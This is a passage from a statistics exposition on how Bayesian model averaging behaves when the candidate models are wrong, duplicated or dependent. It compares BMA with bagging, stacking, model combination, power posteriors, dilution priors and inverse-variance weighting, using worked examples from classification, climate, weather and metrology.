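Much of the evidence on BMA with wrong models comes from classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes, such as benign and malignant tumours. A classifier that outputs only a class gives no probability to the data, so researchers commonly add a noise model. It assumes that the classifier's rule is correct but that chance corrupts each label with probability ε. If r of the n labels agree with the classifier, its likelihood is

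$$(1-\varepsilon)^{r}\,\varepsilon^{\,n-r}$$

Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011), in *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, apply this to two classifiers that get 95 and 94 out of 100 cases right, with ε set to each one's own error rate. The ratio of their weights is

$$\frac{0.95^{95}\times 0.05^{5}}{0.94^{94}\times 0.06^{6}} \approx 17$$

One extra correct answer replaces a factor of about 0.05 with a factor of about 0.95, which favors the better classifier by roughly 17 to 1. With 1,000 cases and the same accuracies, the better classifier has ten extra correct answers, which raises the ratio to the tenth power, about 2.3 trillion to 1.

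Those odds overstate the evidence that one classifier is better than the other. If the two make independent errors, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 3.2 percentage points with 100 cases and 1.0 point with 1,000, so two equally good classifiers would differ by a point or more on 1,000 cases about one time in three. The 2.3 trillion is the odds that one rule rather than the other produced the labels, given that exactly one of them did.

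### Domingos's experiments and Minka's reply

Leo Breiman introduced *bagging* in 1996. It trains each model in an ensemble on a random resample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and gives each model one vote. Bagging often beats a single model, and one proposed explanation was that it roughly imitates BMA. Pedro Domingos tested this explanation on 26 data sets in *Why Does Bagging Work?* (1997). If it were right, replacing the equal votes with posterior weights should have improved the results. Posterior weights made them worse on a large majority of the data sets, in ensembles of 10, 25, 50 and 100 models.

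Domingos then trained a single set of rules on many artificial cases that the bagged ensemble had labelled. On 18 of the 22 data sets where bagging had helped, the new rules were also more accurate than the rules learned directly from the data. The new rules were typically two to six times as complex. This supported a different explanation, that bagging works because the combined vote can express a more complicated rule than the learning algorithm would produce by itself.

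A second study, *Bayesian Averaging of Classifiers and the Overfitting Problem* (Domingos, 2000), compared BMA with bagging and partitioning, another simple method, and found that BMA had consistently higher error rates. The conference slides of Monteith and colleagues reproduce the results for 26 data sets. Mean accuracy was 78.68% for bagging, 76.89% for a single model and 76.55% for BMA. Bagging beat BMA on 19 of the data sets and lost on five. Domingos attributed BMA's higher error rates to overfitting. Among many candidate models, some will fit the training data well by luck, and BMA gives them nearly all the weight.

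Minka replied that the results were not surprising, since BMA is only soft model selection. For example, three overlapping circles lie on a plane, and the true label of a point is "o" if it is inside at least two of them and "x" otherwise. The list has three hypotheses, one per circle, and each labels a point "o" if it is inside that circle.

An equal vote among the three hypotheses is always right, since "at least two circles" is the same as "a majority". At a point inside exactly one circle, only that circle's hypothesis is wrong, and at a point inside exactly two, only the remaining circle's hypothesis is wrong. No two hypotheses err at the same point, so their errors are negatively correlated. If each mislabels a fifth of the points, the correlation between any two hypotheses' errors is −0.25.

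BMA does not use this information. Under the noise model, the weights depend only on how many labels each hypothesis gets right. With ε at 20%, each extra correct answer multiplies a weight by 4. If the top circle is one correct answer ahead of two tied rivals, it has 4/6 of the weight and determines every label alone, so the ensemble's accuracy drops from 100% to about 80%. In Minka's simulation, the top circle fits slightly better than the others, and BMA gets worse as the training set grows because more data concentrate the weight on that circle.

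Minka adds that even if two hypotheses had error rates of 20% and 19.99%, BMA would eventually put all its weight on the second, though this could take a long time. If the two disagree on 30% of cases, chance differences in their scores are larger than the real difference until about 30 million cases. Long before that, BMA will have given nearly all the weight to one of them, often the wrong one, as in Yang and Zhu's coin example.

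Minka proposed keeping the Bayesian method but changing the hypotheses. An analyst can assume that a weighted combination of the circles, rather than a single circle, produced the labels, and average over the possible combinations. The equal vote is one of these combinations, so the posterior weight will move towards it.

### Clarke's comparison with stacking

The disagreement so far concerned votes among classifiers. In *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, Bertrand Clarke (2003) compared the two methods in regression, where it is possible to control exactly how the listed models differ from the truth. Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined prediction best on held-out data.

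In the opening example, the list has three models. One uses variables 1 to 3, another 4 to 6 and the last 7 to 9. Clarke generated samples of 100 observations from four different true models and measured the *risk*, the average squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients:

| Variables in the true model | BMA | Stacking | Most probable model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.03 | 0.043 | 0.03 |
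| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1, 2, 4, 10 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 1, 2, 10, 11 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

BMA performs better in the first row, where the true model is on the list. Stacking performs better in the next two rows, where the true model includes variables from more than one listed model, so a combination can get closer to it than any single model. In the last row, none of the models contains variables 10 and 11, and only the model with variables 1 to 3 is useful. Mixing in the others adds noise, so BMA does slightly better by concentrating its weight on the nearest model.

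Clarke's further experiments show that a small departure from the listed models can greatly increase BMA's risk. When the truth was a sum of three variables and one listed model matched it, BMA had a risk of 0.043. When Clarke raised two of the three variables to the powers 0.8 and 1.2, BMA's risk rose to 6.25. The best of four versions of stacking had a risk of 4.53 on the altered data, and the other three did about as badly as BMA. But the version that did best on the altered data was by far the worst when the true model was on the list, with a risk of 0.412. Comparing BMA with the best of the four versions, picked after seeing the results, therefore overstates stacking's advantage.

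BMA also did well on a list of models that used the subsets of four variables. When the true model also included the product of two variables, which no listed model contained, BMA's risk was 1.20 and the best stacking version's was 1.22. When it included the square of a variable instead, stacking did slightly better, with a risk of 1.58 against BMA's 1.61. Slides by Monteith and colleagues summarize the 2003 study as "BMA is vastly outperformed by stacking", which overstates the result. Clarke thought that BMA does better when the true model is on the list or very near it, and that stacking is usually better further away, especially if the missing part is jagged or changes steeply. Clarke suggested starting with a varied list and stacking, using the results to narrow the list, and switching to BMA once the remaining models are close to the truth.

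These simulations use independent variables and noise about the same size as the effects. Clarke stresses that the results are narrow and that changing the relative sizes can reverse which method performs better.

### Averaging over combinations

Monteith and colleagues put Minka's proposal into practice and called it *Bayesian model combination*. They trained ten decision trees on resamples of the data, as in bagging. They gave each tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, for 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible combinations, and scaled the weights in each combination to sum to one. They treated each combination as a single classifier, gave all of them equal priors, calculated their posterior probabilities with the noise model, and averaged their predictions. Bagging and BMA used the same ten trees, so the three methods differed only in how they weighted the trees. The comparison also included a single tree and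 *boosting*, which trains members one after another with more emphasis on the cases that earlier members got wrong.

The researchers tested all five methods on 50 public data sets, the 26 from Domingos's study and 24 more:

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Average rank behind model combination |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 82.37 | 1.26 |
| Bagging | 82.79 | 0.81 |
| Boosting | 83.62 | 0.18 |
| BMA | 81.64 | 1.25 |
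| Model combination | 83.93 | – |

The last column comes from ranking the five methods on each data set and averaging the ranks. Average ranks had to differ by more than 0.87 to be significant at the 5% level, so model combination was significantly better than a single tree and BMA, but not bagging or boosting. The abstract nevertheless presents it as outperforming both. A refined version, which drew the weights at random and steered the search towards good combinations, reached 84.02% and raised the rank difference from bagging to 0.87, the threshold.

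The mean accuracies are a poor guide to how much BMA loses to bagging, because three of the 50 data sets account for most of the gap. Summed over all 50, the gap is 57.5 percentage points, of which 48.9 come from yeast (31.20% for BMA against 60.04% for bagging), cmc (41.96% against 53.63%) and lenses (58.33% against 66.67%). Lenses has only 24 cases, so its gap amounts to two cases. On the other 47 data sets, BMA trails bagging by an average of 0.18 points.

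Soft model selection cannot explain the yeast result. If BMA had put all its weight on one of the ten trees, it should have scored about as well as the single tree, which scored 56.00%. Its 31.20% is the share of the largest class, 463 of the 1,484 proteins, so a program that always predicted that class would get the same score. A possible cause is rounding. Ten-fold cross-validation leaves about 1,336 training cases, and a tree that mislabels 30% of them has a likelihood of about 10⁻³⁵⁴. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds positive numbers below about 10⁻³²⁴ to zero, so a program that multiplies the factors directly, rather than adding logarithms, would set every weight to zero. The cmc data set is almost as large and just as hard, so the same fault could have affected it.

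The advantage of model combination over BMA is more robust. Leaving out the same three data sets shrinks it from 2.29 points to 1.1, and the rank test gives a loss of 29 points no more weight than a small one. Two of the 50 rows, bupa and liver-disorders, have identical results, so the study has at most 49 independent comparisons.

Monteith and colleagues also built a test that suited BMA. They used a small neural network with five layers, each dividing the input space into tiles, and treated the layers as members of an ensemble. The target function had a single straight boundary that lined up with a tile edge in one layer, so that layer could reproduce it exactly. BMA's error was 0.006, against 0.071 for bagging. On a wavy function that no single layer could match, BMA's error was 0.270 and bagging's was 0.109.

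## When observations or models are counted twice

BMA can give bad weights even when the true model is among the candidates. It takes the likelihood and the prior over models as given, and people usually build both by assuming independence. If the observations depend on each other, multiplying their separate probabilities counts some of the evidence more than once, and equal priors count one idea more than once when several models are near-duplicates.

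### Ten flips recorded ten times

Suppose the coin from the earlier example gives seven heads in ten flips, and a software fault then writes every flip to the file ten times. The analyst who opens the file sees 100 flips with 70 heads. With equal priors, the original ten flips gave odds of 1.29 for model F (a fair coin) against model U (an unknown bias). On the copied file the odds are

$$\frac{2^{-100}}{\int_0^1 \theta^{70}(1-\theta)^{30}\,d\theta} \approx 0.0023$$

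Without any new coin flips, the probability of F falls from 0.563 to 0.002 and the forecast for the next flip rises from 0.573 to 0.696.

The ten real flips slightly favoured F, but the copied file favours U. A bias of 0.7 makes the ten flips 2.28 times as probable as F does, and on the copied file that ratio becomes 2.28¹⁰, or about 3,700. U also averages over all the other biases, which reduces its likelihood to 34% of the maximum with ten flips and to 11% with 100. Copying therefore increases the advantage in fit more than a thousandfold but only triples the penalty for averaging.

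The correct likelihood comes from a rule that holds for any data:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

If records are independent under each model, an analyst can ignore the earlier records when calculating the probability of the next one. A copied flip has probability 1 under both models given the earlier records, so the copies cancel and the odds return to 1.29.

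### Readings that resemble the last one

Exact copies are rare, but many series are autocorrelated, meaning that each error resembles the one before it. In the earlier thermometer example, a technician compared the instrument with a reference for 100 hours and found an average difference of 0.06°C, with a scatter of 0.2°C. If the correlation between one hour's error and the next is φ, and it dies away geometrically after that, the variance of the average is approximately

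$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

With φ = 0.6 the last factor is 4, so 100 hours give the technician as much information about the average as 25 independent hours would. The next table uses the same average and scatter, equal priors on the two models, and a prior standard deviation of 0.2°C for the bias.

| Correlation between successive errors | Equivalent independent hours | Average in standard errors from zero | Probability of no bias |
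|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 54 | 2.2 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 1.5 | 0.63 |

A technician who ignores a correlation of 0.6 would recalibrate an instrument that is probably sound. BIC has the same problem because its formula contains the number of observations. Clyde and George list choosing that number for dependent data among the difficulties of using BIC.

Hydrologists often compare several groundwater models of an aquifer using BIC or similar criteria, and the best model frequently gets close to 100% of the weight. *Effects of error covariance structure on estimation of model averaging weights* argues that the data and existing knowledge cannot justify such weights, and attributes them to the covariance matrix that analysts use for the errors. A model that puts the water table too high at one well will probably do so at the next well too, so these errors are not independent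 evidence.

### Modelling the dependence

The direct remedy is to model how the observations depend on each other and use the correct likelihood. For the thermometer, the expected error in each hour's reading would be the bias plus φ times the difference between the previous hour's error and the bias. The analyst must then estimate φ and be right that the correlation decays geometrically over time.

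Often nobody knows the right form for the correlations. Physicists who simulate quarks and gluons on a grid generate each configuration from the previous one, so successive results are correlated. *Towards fully bayesian analyses in Lattice QCD* (2023) proposes an autoregressive model, in which each value depends on a few earlier ones, but concedes that theory provides very little information about how the correlations in these simulations behave. The older alternative is binning, which averages the series in blocks and treats the block averages as independent. Binning needs no model of the dependence, but the blocks must be much longer than the correlations last, so a short series yields only a few.

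Olson, An and colleagues (2019), in *Accounting for skill in trend, variability, and autocorrelation facilitates better multi-model projections*, weighted climate models by how well they match an observed series. They treated year-to-year variability as autocorrelated and averaged over its unknown strength. Each model also has its own long-term error, which persists from year to year, and they could not justify any standard distribution for it. They estimated its likely size by pooling the gaps between each model's trend and that of the next-closest model. They then widened these gaps by a factor chosen so that 90% intervals had the correct coverage in tests where one model stood in for the real climate. They did not fit the factor to the observations, because modellers have already tuned their models to match the past. They call the result "quasi-Bayesian", which is fair, since two of its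 ingredients come from outside Bayes' theorem.

### Raising the likelihood to a power

The other remedy keeps the simple likelihood but reduces its influence. The analyst replaces p(D | θ) with

$$p(D \mid \theta)^{\eta}, \qquad 0 < \eta < 1$$

and applies Bayes' theorem as usual. *Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) calls the result a power posterior and η the learning rate. At η = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and as η falls towards zero the prior takes over.

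For the copied coin file, η = 0.1 exactly corrects the double counting by turning θ⁷⁰(1 − θ)³⁰ back into θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which restores F's probability to 0.563. The power has to be applied to the likelihood before averaging over θ. Raising the final odds of 0.0023 to the power 0.1 instead gives F a probability of 0.35, because the penalty on U's flexibility has already been calculated for 100 flips.

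For the thermometer, η = 0.25 gives the correct uncertainty about the average when φ is 0.6, but no single power is right for every question about the same data. Suppose the technician ran the thermometer's fan only in alternate hours, to learn whether it affects the readings. Neighbouring hours share much of their error, which cancels when the technician compares them, so the variance of the estimated difference is about a quarter of what it would be if the errors were independent. A power of 0.25 instead gives a variance four times the independent value, which is 16 times too large.

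A likelihood raised to a power also no longer adds up to one over all possible data sets. The resulting weights are useful but are not strictly posterior model probabilities.

According to *Semi-Modular Inference*, the power η corrects Bayesian inference, so it has to be chosen by an outside criterion, such as the predictive loss on test data. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes that the existing methods for choosing it reflect different goals. Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, tried taking the lowest power at which the observed data do not look surprising, at the 10% level, compared with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examined this kind of check in ordinary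 regression with normal errors. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same p-value for every power. If it is unknown and has a standard reference prior, the p-value does not depend on the data, so the rule picks the same power whatever the observations are. The thermometer comparison is a problem of this type, so the check would not help the technician choose η.

A fixed power also does little to stop weight from concentrating on one wrong model, because the log odds still grow in proportion to the number of observations, only more slowly. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior (*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, 2015) assumes that the recorded data are only close to what a model would produce. In practice this gives a power of about α/(α + n), where a larger α means more trust in the models. The n observations then count as nα/(α + n) observations, which is never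 more than α.

With α = 50, 10,000 flips count as just under 50. In the earlier example of a fair coin with candidate models of 0.42 and 0.6, this lowers the typical odds for 0.42 after 10,000 flips from 10³² to about 1.4, and the forecast moves from 0.42 to 0.49. The drawback is that if the true probability is 0.42, the typical weight on the true model levels off at about 0.96, however many flips there are.

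The gain in prediction from a single model is smaller. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) shows that, with a fixed power, the difference between the power posterior's forecasts and the ordinary posterior's vanishes as the sample grows, even if the model is wrong. This result does not apply to the coarsened posterior, because that posterior never concentrates.

### Ten models, two ideas

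*Quantifying the Quark-Gluon Plasma* (Everett, 2021) describes ten models, nine of them nearly identical, perhaps because they share almost all their physics. If the data support all ten equally, equal priors give the tenth model a weight of 0.1 and the other nine a combined weight of 0.9. A prior that gives each distinct idea the same probability would give the tenth model a weight of 0.5. If the tenth model forecasts economic growth of 2% and the others forecast 3%, the average is 2.9% with equal priors on the models and 2.5% with equal priors on the ideas.

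This result is consistent with Bayes' theorem. If a mint had ten machines, nine of them set up almost identically, and each made a tenth of the coins, the nine similar machines would correctly get a combined probability of 0.9. But the number of variants on a list of scientific models usually depends on how many someone found convenient to write down.

When there are plenty of data, copying models distorts the results less than copying observations. Nine near-duplicate models multiply the odds in favour of their shared idea by nine, whatever the sample size, so strong evidence can outweigh this effect. Copying every observation ten times multiplies the log odds between two fixed models by ten, and the resulting error grows with the sample size.

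In regression, the duplicates come from correlated variables. George (2010), in *Dilution Priors*, considers a variable X₁ that is unrelated to the others, X₂ to X_p, which are practically identical. There are effectively only four models: no variables, X₁ alone, the group alone, or both. A sensible prior would give each 1/4. With ten variables and equal priors on all 1,024 subsets, X₁ alone gets 1/1,024, and the prior probability that the model includes at least one variable from the group is 99.8%. Each further copy halves the prior on X₁ alone.

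### Dilution priors

George's remedy is a *dilution prior*, which assigns probability to neighbourhoods of similar models and then divides each neighbourhood's share among its models. George suggests three ways to build one.

One way to avoid counting similar models twice is to simulate random data unrelated to the real outcome and record which model of a given size fits best. A model's prior probability is the share of simulations in which it fits best, so similar models divide that probability between them. The calculation takes a lot of computation because it has to consider every subset of the variables.

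A method that needs much less computation multiplies each model's prior by the determinant of the correlation matrix of its variables. For two variables with correlation r this is 1 − r², so a model containing two variables with a correlation of 0.95 keeps about a tenth of its prior. However, the determinant depends only on correlations within a model. If nine models each contain a different one of nine nearly identical variables, every determinant is 1 and no prior is diluted.

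The most general method, which J. M. Steele suggested to George, makes each model's prior proportional to the sum of its distances from all the others. Three equally distant models each get 1/3. If two of them become identical, they get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2. Applied to Everett's ten models, the rule gives the odd one exactly 0.5. But it does not always give distinct ideas equal weight. With two unique models and eight copies of a third, where the three ideas are equally far apart, the unique models get 0.26 each and the copies 0.47 together, when each idea should get a third. Equal priors on all ten models would do much worse, giving the three ideas 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

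All of this requires a definition of the distance between models. George offers several, which may disagree, including the angle between the spaces that two sets of variables span and the difference between the probabilities that two models assign to possible data. Two models can make nearly identical predictions within the range of the existing data and very different ones outside it, so whether they count as one model or two depends on where the forecast will apply.

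Steel reports that Moser and Hofmarcher compared three choices of prior on data about economic growth in Africa: equal priors, a dilution prior built by simulation, and a prior that admits an interaction between variables only if both variables are also in the model. Predictive performance was similar under all three, but the probabilities that particular variables belong in the model differed widely. The choice of prior therefore matters less for forecasting growth than for learning what causes it.

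Dilution also has side effects. George advises against using it to compare two particular models, since their relative standing should not depend on which other models are included. *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018) describes a problem with a popular selection rule that keeps every variable whose probability of belonging is at least one half. Suppose a variable has nine copies and the probability that at least one belongs is 90%. If the prior spreads the group's probability evenly over its possible subsets, each copy has a probability of only about 45%, so the rule drops them all.

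*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) observes that stacking is immune to duplication, because a second copy of a model adds no new combination to choose from.

### Climate models that share code

Climate modelling centres borrow ocean, land and atmosphere components from one another, so a collection of 40 models contains far fewer than 40 separate attempts to represent the climate. Everett cites a climate study with about 40 models, where measuring the correlations between them was essential to setting the weights.

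One scheme for doing this scores the similarity of every pair of models from 0 to 1 and divides each model's performance weight by one plus the sum of its similarities to the others. Suppose 40 models perform equally well, three are versions of the same model with a similarity of 0.8 to each other, and the rest are unrelated. The scheme divides the weight of each of the three by 2.6. Together they get 3.0% of the total weight instead of 7.5%, a little more than the 2.6% that a single unrelated model gets.

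It is hard to decide which models count as similar. If the score compares the models' output, it penalises two models that agree because both are right, and the penalty grows as models improve and converge on the real climate. Comparing their errors against past observations avoids this, but the errors that matter are in the projections, and these cannot yet be measured. A score based on shared code misses the similarity between models that were written separately but make the same simplification.

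Near-duplicate models affect the error estimate as well as the prior. Olson and colleagues gave their climate models equal priors and estimated a single error for all of them from one pooled set of gaps between models. Near-duplicates add gaps of almost zero to that set, which lowers the estimated error for all the models. The tests that set the stretching factor may not fully correct for this, because the model standing in for the real climate may have a near-duplicate among the models used to forecast it, whereas the real climate has none.

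### Ensemble BMA in weather forecasting

A weather service runs its model many times from slightly different starting conditions and gets an ensemble of forecasts. The forecasts usually lie too close together, so the actual weather falls outside their range too often. In 2005 Adrian Raftery and colleagues introduced a method that they called Bayesian model averaging to correct this, first for 48-hour forecasts of temperature and pressure from a five-member ensemble in the North American Pacific Northwest. Baran (2013), in *Probabilistic wind speed forecasting using Bayesian model averaging with truncated normal components*, sets out the method. For temperature, the forecast distribution is

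$$p(x \mid f_1,\dots,f_M) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} w_k\, g(x \mid a_k + b_k f_k,\ \sigma)$$

where f_k is member k's forecast, a_k and b_k correct its bias, and g is a normal curve with standard deviation σ.

This looks like the BMA formula, but the method chooses the weights to maximise the likelihood of recent observations, which is a product over past cases of the weighted sum above. This is the mixture from the previous section, in which a different member can be best on each occasion. An algorithm starts from guessed weights and calculates, for each past case, the probability that each member was the best one. It averages these probabilities over the cases to get new weights, and repeats until they settle. A weight of 0.3 therefore means roughly that the member is best 30% of the time. The weights need not concentrate on one member as the record grows, because the method does not try to identify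 a single true member.

The likelihood still assumes that forecast errors are independent across places and times, which they are not. But copying every past case ten times would not change the fitted weights, because it multiplies the log-likelihood of every set of weights by ten and so does not move the maximum. Dependence makes the weights less reliable than they would be with the same number of independent cases, but it does not push them towards 0 or 1 as it does in true BMA.

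The method can also handle interchangeable members. The Hungarian weather service's ensemble has 11: a control run started from the best estimate of current conditions and ten runs started from randomly altered versions of that estimate. The altered runs have no identity that lasts from one forecast to the next, so any difference between their fitted weights would be noise. Baran, Horányi and Nemoda (2013), in *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods*, therefore gave the control a weight w and each of the others (1 − w)/10. The group does not automatically gain influence by being large, because its total weight is fitted to the data.

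They tested the method on temperature forecasts for ten Hungarian cities over 323 days, fitting it each time to the previous 35 days. If the real temperature behaved like one more member of the ensemble, it would fall within the range of the 11 forecasts 10/12, or 83.3%, of the time, but it did so 60.5% of the time. After BMA, intervals meant to cover 83.3% of cases covered 83.0%, and their average width grew from 4.0 to 5.1 degrees. The typical error of the central forecast shrank much less, from 1.57 to 1.51 degrees, so most of the benefit came from a more realistic spread.

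EMOS, a rival method that fits one normal curve to the whole ensemble, had a slightly smaller typical error of 1.48 degrees, but its intervals were too wide and covered 87.6% of cases. Baran and colleagues preferred BMA overall for its calibration.

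## Combining independent estimates of one quantity

*Jackknife variance estimation for general two-sample statistics* (Steland and Chang, 2017) describes how inspectors check the octane level of petrol. They take many rough readings at the pump with cheap handheld devices and send a few samples to a government laboratory for precise analysis. Both methods measure the same quantity, and the inspectors want an average that gives the laboratory results more weight but still uses the pump readings.

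### Minimising the variance

Let x₁ to x_M be the members' estimates of a quantity μ. Suppose that each is unbiased, that member i's error has variance σᵢ², and that the errors are independent. A weighted average Σwᵢxᵢ has expected value μΣwᵢ, so it is unbiased for every μ only if the weights sum to one. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big) = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2$$

Independence is what removes the covariance terms that would otherwise appear in this sum.

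To find the smallest variance, move a tiny amount of weight δ from member j to member i. The variance changes by 2δ(wᵢσᵢ² − wⱼσⱼ²). At the minimum no such move can help, so wᵢσᵢ² has to be the same for every member, which means that each weight is proportional to one over the member's variance:

$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \text{Var} = \frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

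These are the inverse-variance weights. Statisticians call 1/σ² the *precision* of an estimate, and the second formula shows that the precisions of independent estimates add.

Suppose estimators A, B and C have error variances of 1, 1 and 4. Their precisions are 1, 1 and 0.25, which sum to 2.25.

| Rule | Weights on A, B, C | Variance of the result |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Equal weights | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.667 |
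| A and B only | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 4/9, 4/9, 1/9 | 0.444 |

C has four times the variance of the others, so averaging with equal weights gives a worse result than leaving C out. With the right weight, C still improves the result.

### The same weights from Bayes' theorem

The derivation above used only variances. A Bayesian analyst needs the whole distribution of the errors, so suppose that they are normal, and start from a flat prior on μ. If the errors are conditionally independent given the truth, the likelihood of all the estimates is the product of the separate likelihoods:

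$$p(\mu \mid x_1,\dots,x_M) \propto \prod_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_i-\mu)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The exponents add up to a quadratic function of μ, so the posterior is normal. Completing the square gives its mean, Σwᵢxᵢ with the inverse-variance weights, and its variance, 1/Σ(1/σⱼ²). If A, B and C report 10, 11 and 14, the posterior has a mean of 10.9 and a standard deviation of 0.67. The flat prior's unknown constant cancels here, so it doesn't cause the problem it caused for BMA.

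Each weight is therefore the member's share of the posterior precision. C gets 1/9 because it supplies 0.25 of the 2.25 units. These can be called posterior weights because they come from the posterior for the quantity, and they are optimal because the members' errors are independent. However, 1/9 is not the probability that C is true.

It is also not the probability that C is closest to the truth, which is 18% with these variances, compared with 41% each for A and B. According to *Combining forecasts* (Clemen, 1989), Bunn proposed combining forecasts based on how likely each was to outperform the others. French and Bunn then debated in the early 1980s whether to use those probabilities or the probabilities that a model represents the true process.

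A normal prior fits into the same formula as one more member, with its own mean and precision. But the formula overcounts the prior if the members have already used it. *Optimal Linear Opinion Pools* considers a group who share a prior, see different data and each report a posterior. Suppose the prior has a variance of 2 and each of two people reports a posterior variance of 1. Half of each person's precision comes from the prior, so multiplying the two posteriors counts the prior twice and gives a variance of 0.5. Subtracting the prior's precision once gives the correct precision, 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and a variance of 0.67.

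### The same reports under both rules

Suppose two sources report normal distributions for an unknown quantity, with means of 0 and 4 and a variance of 1 each. An analyst who regards them as rival models with equal posterior probabilities averages the two densities, while one who regards them as independent measurements multiplies the densities and rescales the product.

| | BMA with equal weights | Independent measurements |
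|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 5 | 0.5 |
| Shape | Two peaks, near 0 and 4 | One peak, at 2 |
| Probability of a value between 1 and 3 | 16% | 84% |

The BMA variance is 5, the sum of the variance within each model (1) and the variance between models (4). The rules give the same mean, 2, so an analyst who acts only on the mean would not notice that they differ on almost everything else, including whether 2 is a likely value.

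The right answer depends on what the middle value would imply. If the sources are two laboratories that weighed the same object, a true value of 2 means that each missed by two standard deviations in opposite directions. This is unlucky but possible, and any other value would put one of them even further off. If the sources are two theories, a true value of 2 would make both wrong, which contradicts the BMA assumption that one of them is right.

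*Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* makes a similar distinction for human experts. A decision maker can update on their distributions, as in Winkler and Morris's scheme, or take a weighted average of them, called a linear opinion pool. People often choose the pool because it is simple, but its distribution is too wide when the experts are independent instruments. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that any weighted average of distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. For two independent measurements with variance 1, the squared difference averages 2, so the equal-weight pool has an average variance of 1.5, while the midpoint's mean squared error is 0.5.

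Inverse-variance weights and BMA weights can differ widely for the same models. *Forecast Combination*, a 2010 university lecture, compares 12 small regression models for US economic growth. Their typical errors over the previous 15 years were nearly equal, from 2.32 to 2.46 percentage points, so each model's inverse-variance weight was 8% or 9%. BMA weights calculated from BIC put 75% on one model. The combined forecast for the first quarter of 2010 was 4.4% with inverse-variance weights and 5.1% with BMA weights.

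The equal-weight average of the 12 forecasts had a typical error of 2.18 points, better than the best single model. If the errors had been independent, it would have been about 0.7. All 12 models miss the unforeseeable part of growth, so their errors are correlated and the variance formula greatly understates the error of the average, although the nearly equal weights are sensible. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, found that a combined distribution is quite sensitive to such dependence.

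### Disagreement between the sources

The pooled variance of 0.5 depends only on the two sources' variances, so it would be the same if they had reported 2 and 2, or 0 and 40. But the distance between the estimates is also evidence. The difference between two independent measurements of the same quantity, each with variance 1, has a standard deviation of 1.41, and a gap of 4 or more occurs about once in 200 times. A gap that large suggests that a variance was misjudged or that one source measured something else.

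Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. It depends on a feedback parameter that researchers can estimate both from recent warming and from the last ice age. Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes conditional independence. The less the curves overlap, the narrower their product, so greater disagreement between the estimates can make the combined estimate look more certain. Marvel and Webb (2025) call this the "Twin Peaks" problem in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*.

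Marvel and Webb compare a model in which climate feedback is the same in cold and warm climates with one in which it can depend on the climate's state. With the ice-age evidence from *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020), which they helped to write, the Bayes factor is 1.33 in favour of state dependence. With a different reconstruction of ice-age temperatures it is 0.93, slightly against. If the two models have equal priors, the first figure gives state dependence a weight of 57% and the other model 43%. Marvel and Webb multiply the likelihoods from the lines of evidence within each model, because these measure one parameter, and can average over the models, because these are rivals.

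Pooling is more convincing when the separate estimates agree. Annan and Hargreaves (2006), in *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity*, combined three lines of evidence by multiplying their curves:

| Evidence | Most likely value (°C) | 95% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Twentieth-century warming | 3 | 1 to 10 |
| Cooling after volcanic eruptions | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
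| Last ice age | 2.7 | −0.6 to 6.1 |
| All three multiplied | 2.9 | 1.7 to 4.9 |

None of the three lines of evidence could on its own rule out a climate sensitivity of 6°C, but together they nearly did. They may not be fully independent, because volcanic cooling is also part of the twentieth-century record. To check whether this mattered, Annan and Hargreaves replaced the twentieth-century curve with a flat prior, which raised the 95th percentile for sensitivity only from 4.5°C to 4.7°C. They left out two further lines of evidence, partly because those relied on climate models that might share biases.

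### Allowing for errors that nobody reported

Laboratories that measure the same sample often disagree by more than can be explained by their stated uncertainties. In the *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual*, Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues (2020) explain how NIST, the US standards agency, combines such results. In their main example, six national laboratories measured the pollutant PCB 28 in the same sediment. The results ranged from 31.90 to 35.80 nanograms per gram, with standard uncertainties between 0.29 and 1.03.

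Inverse-variance weights give 33.3 ± 0.18, with 40% of the weight on NIST's own result, which has the smallest uncertainty. But the Canadian laboratory's result is seven standard deviations from NIST's. A common check is *Cochran's Q*, the sum of the estimates' squared distances from the weighted average, each divided by that estimate's variance. With six laboratories, Q would be about 5 if the stated uncertainties were right, but here it is 68.

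Metrologists use the term *dark uncertainty* for whatever the laboratories left out. The usual way to include it is a *random-effects model*, in which each laboratory has an error of its own, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², on top of its reported error. The weights become

$$w_i \propto \frac{1}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}$$

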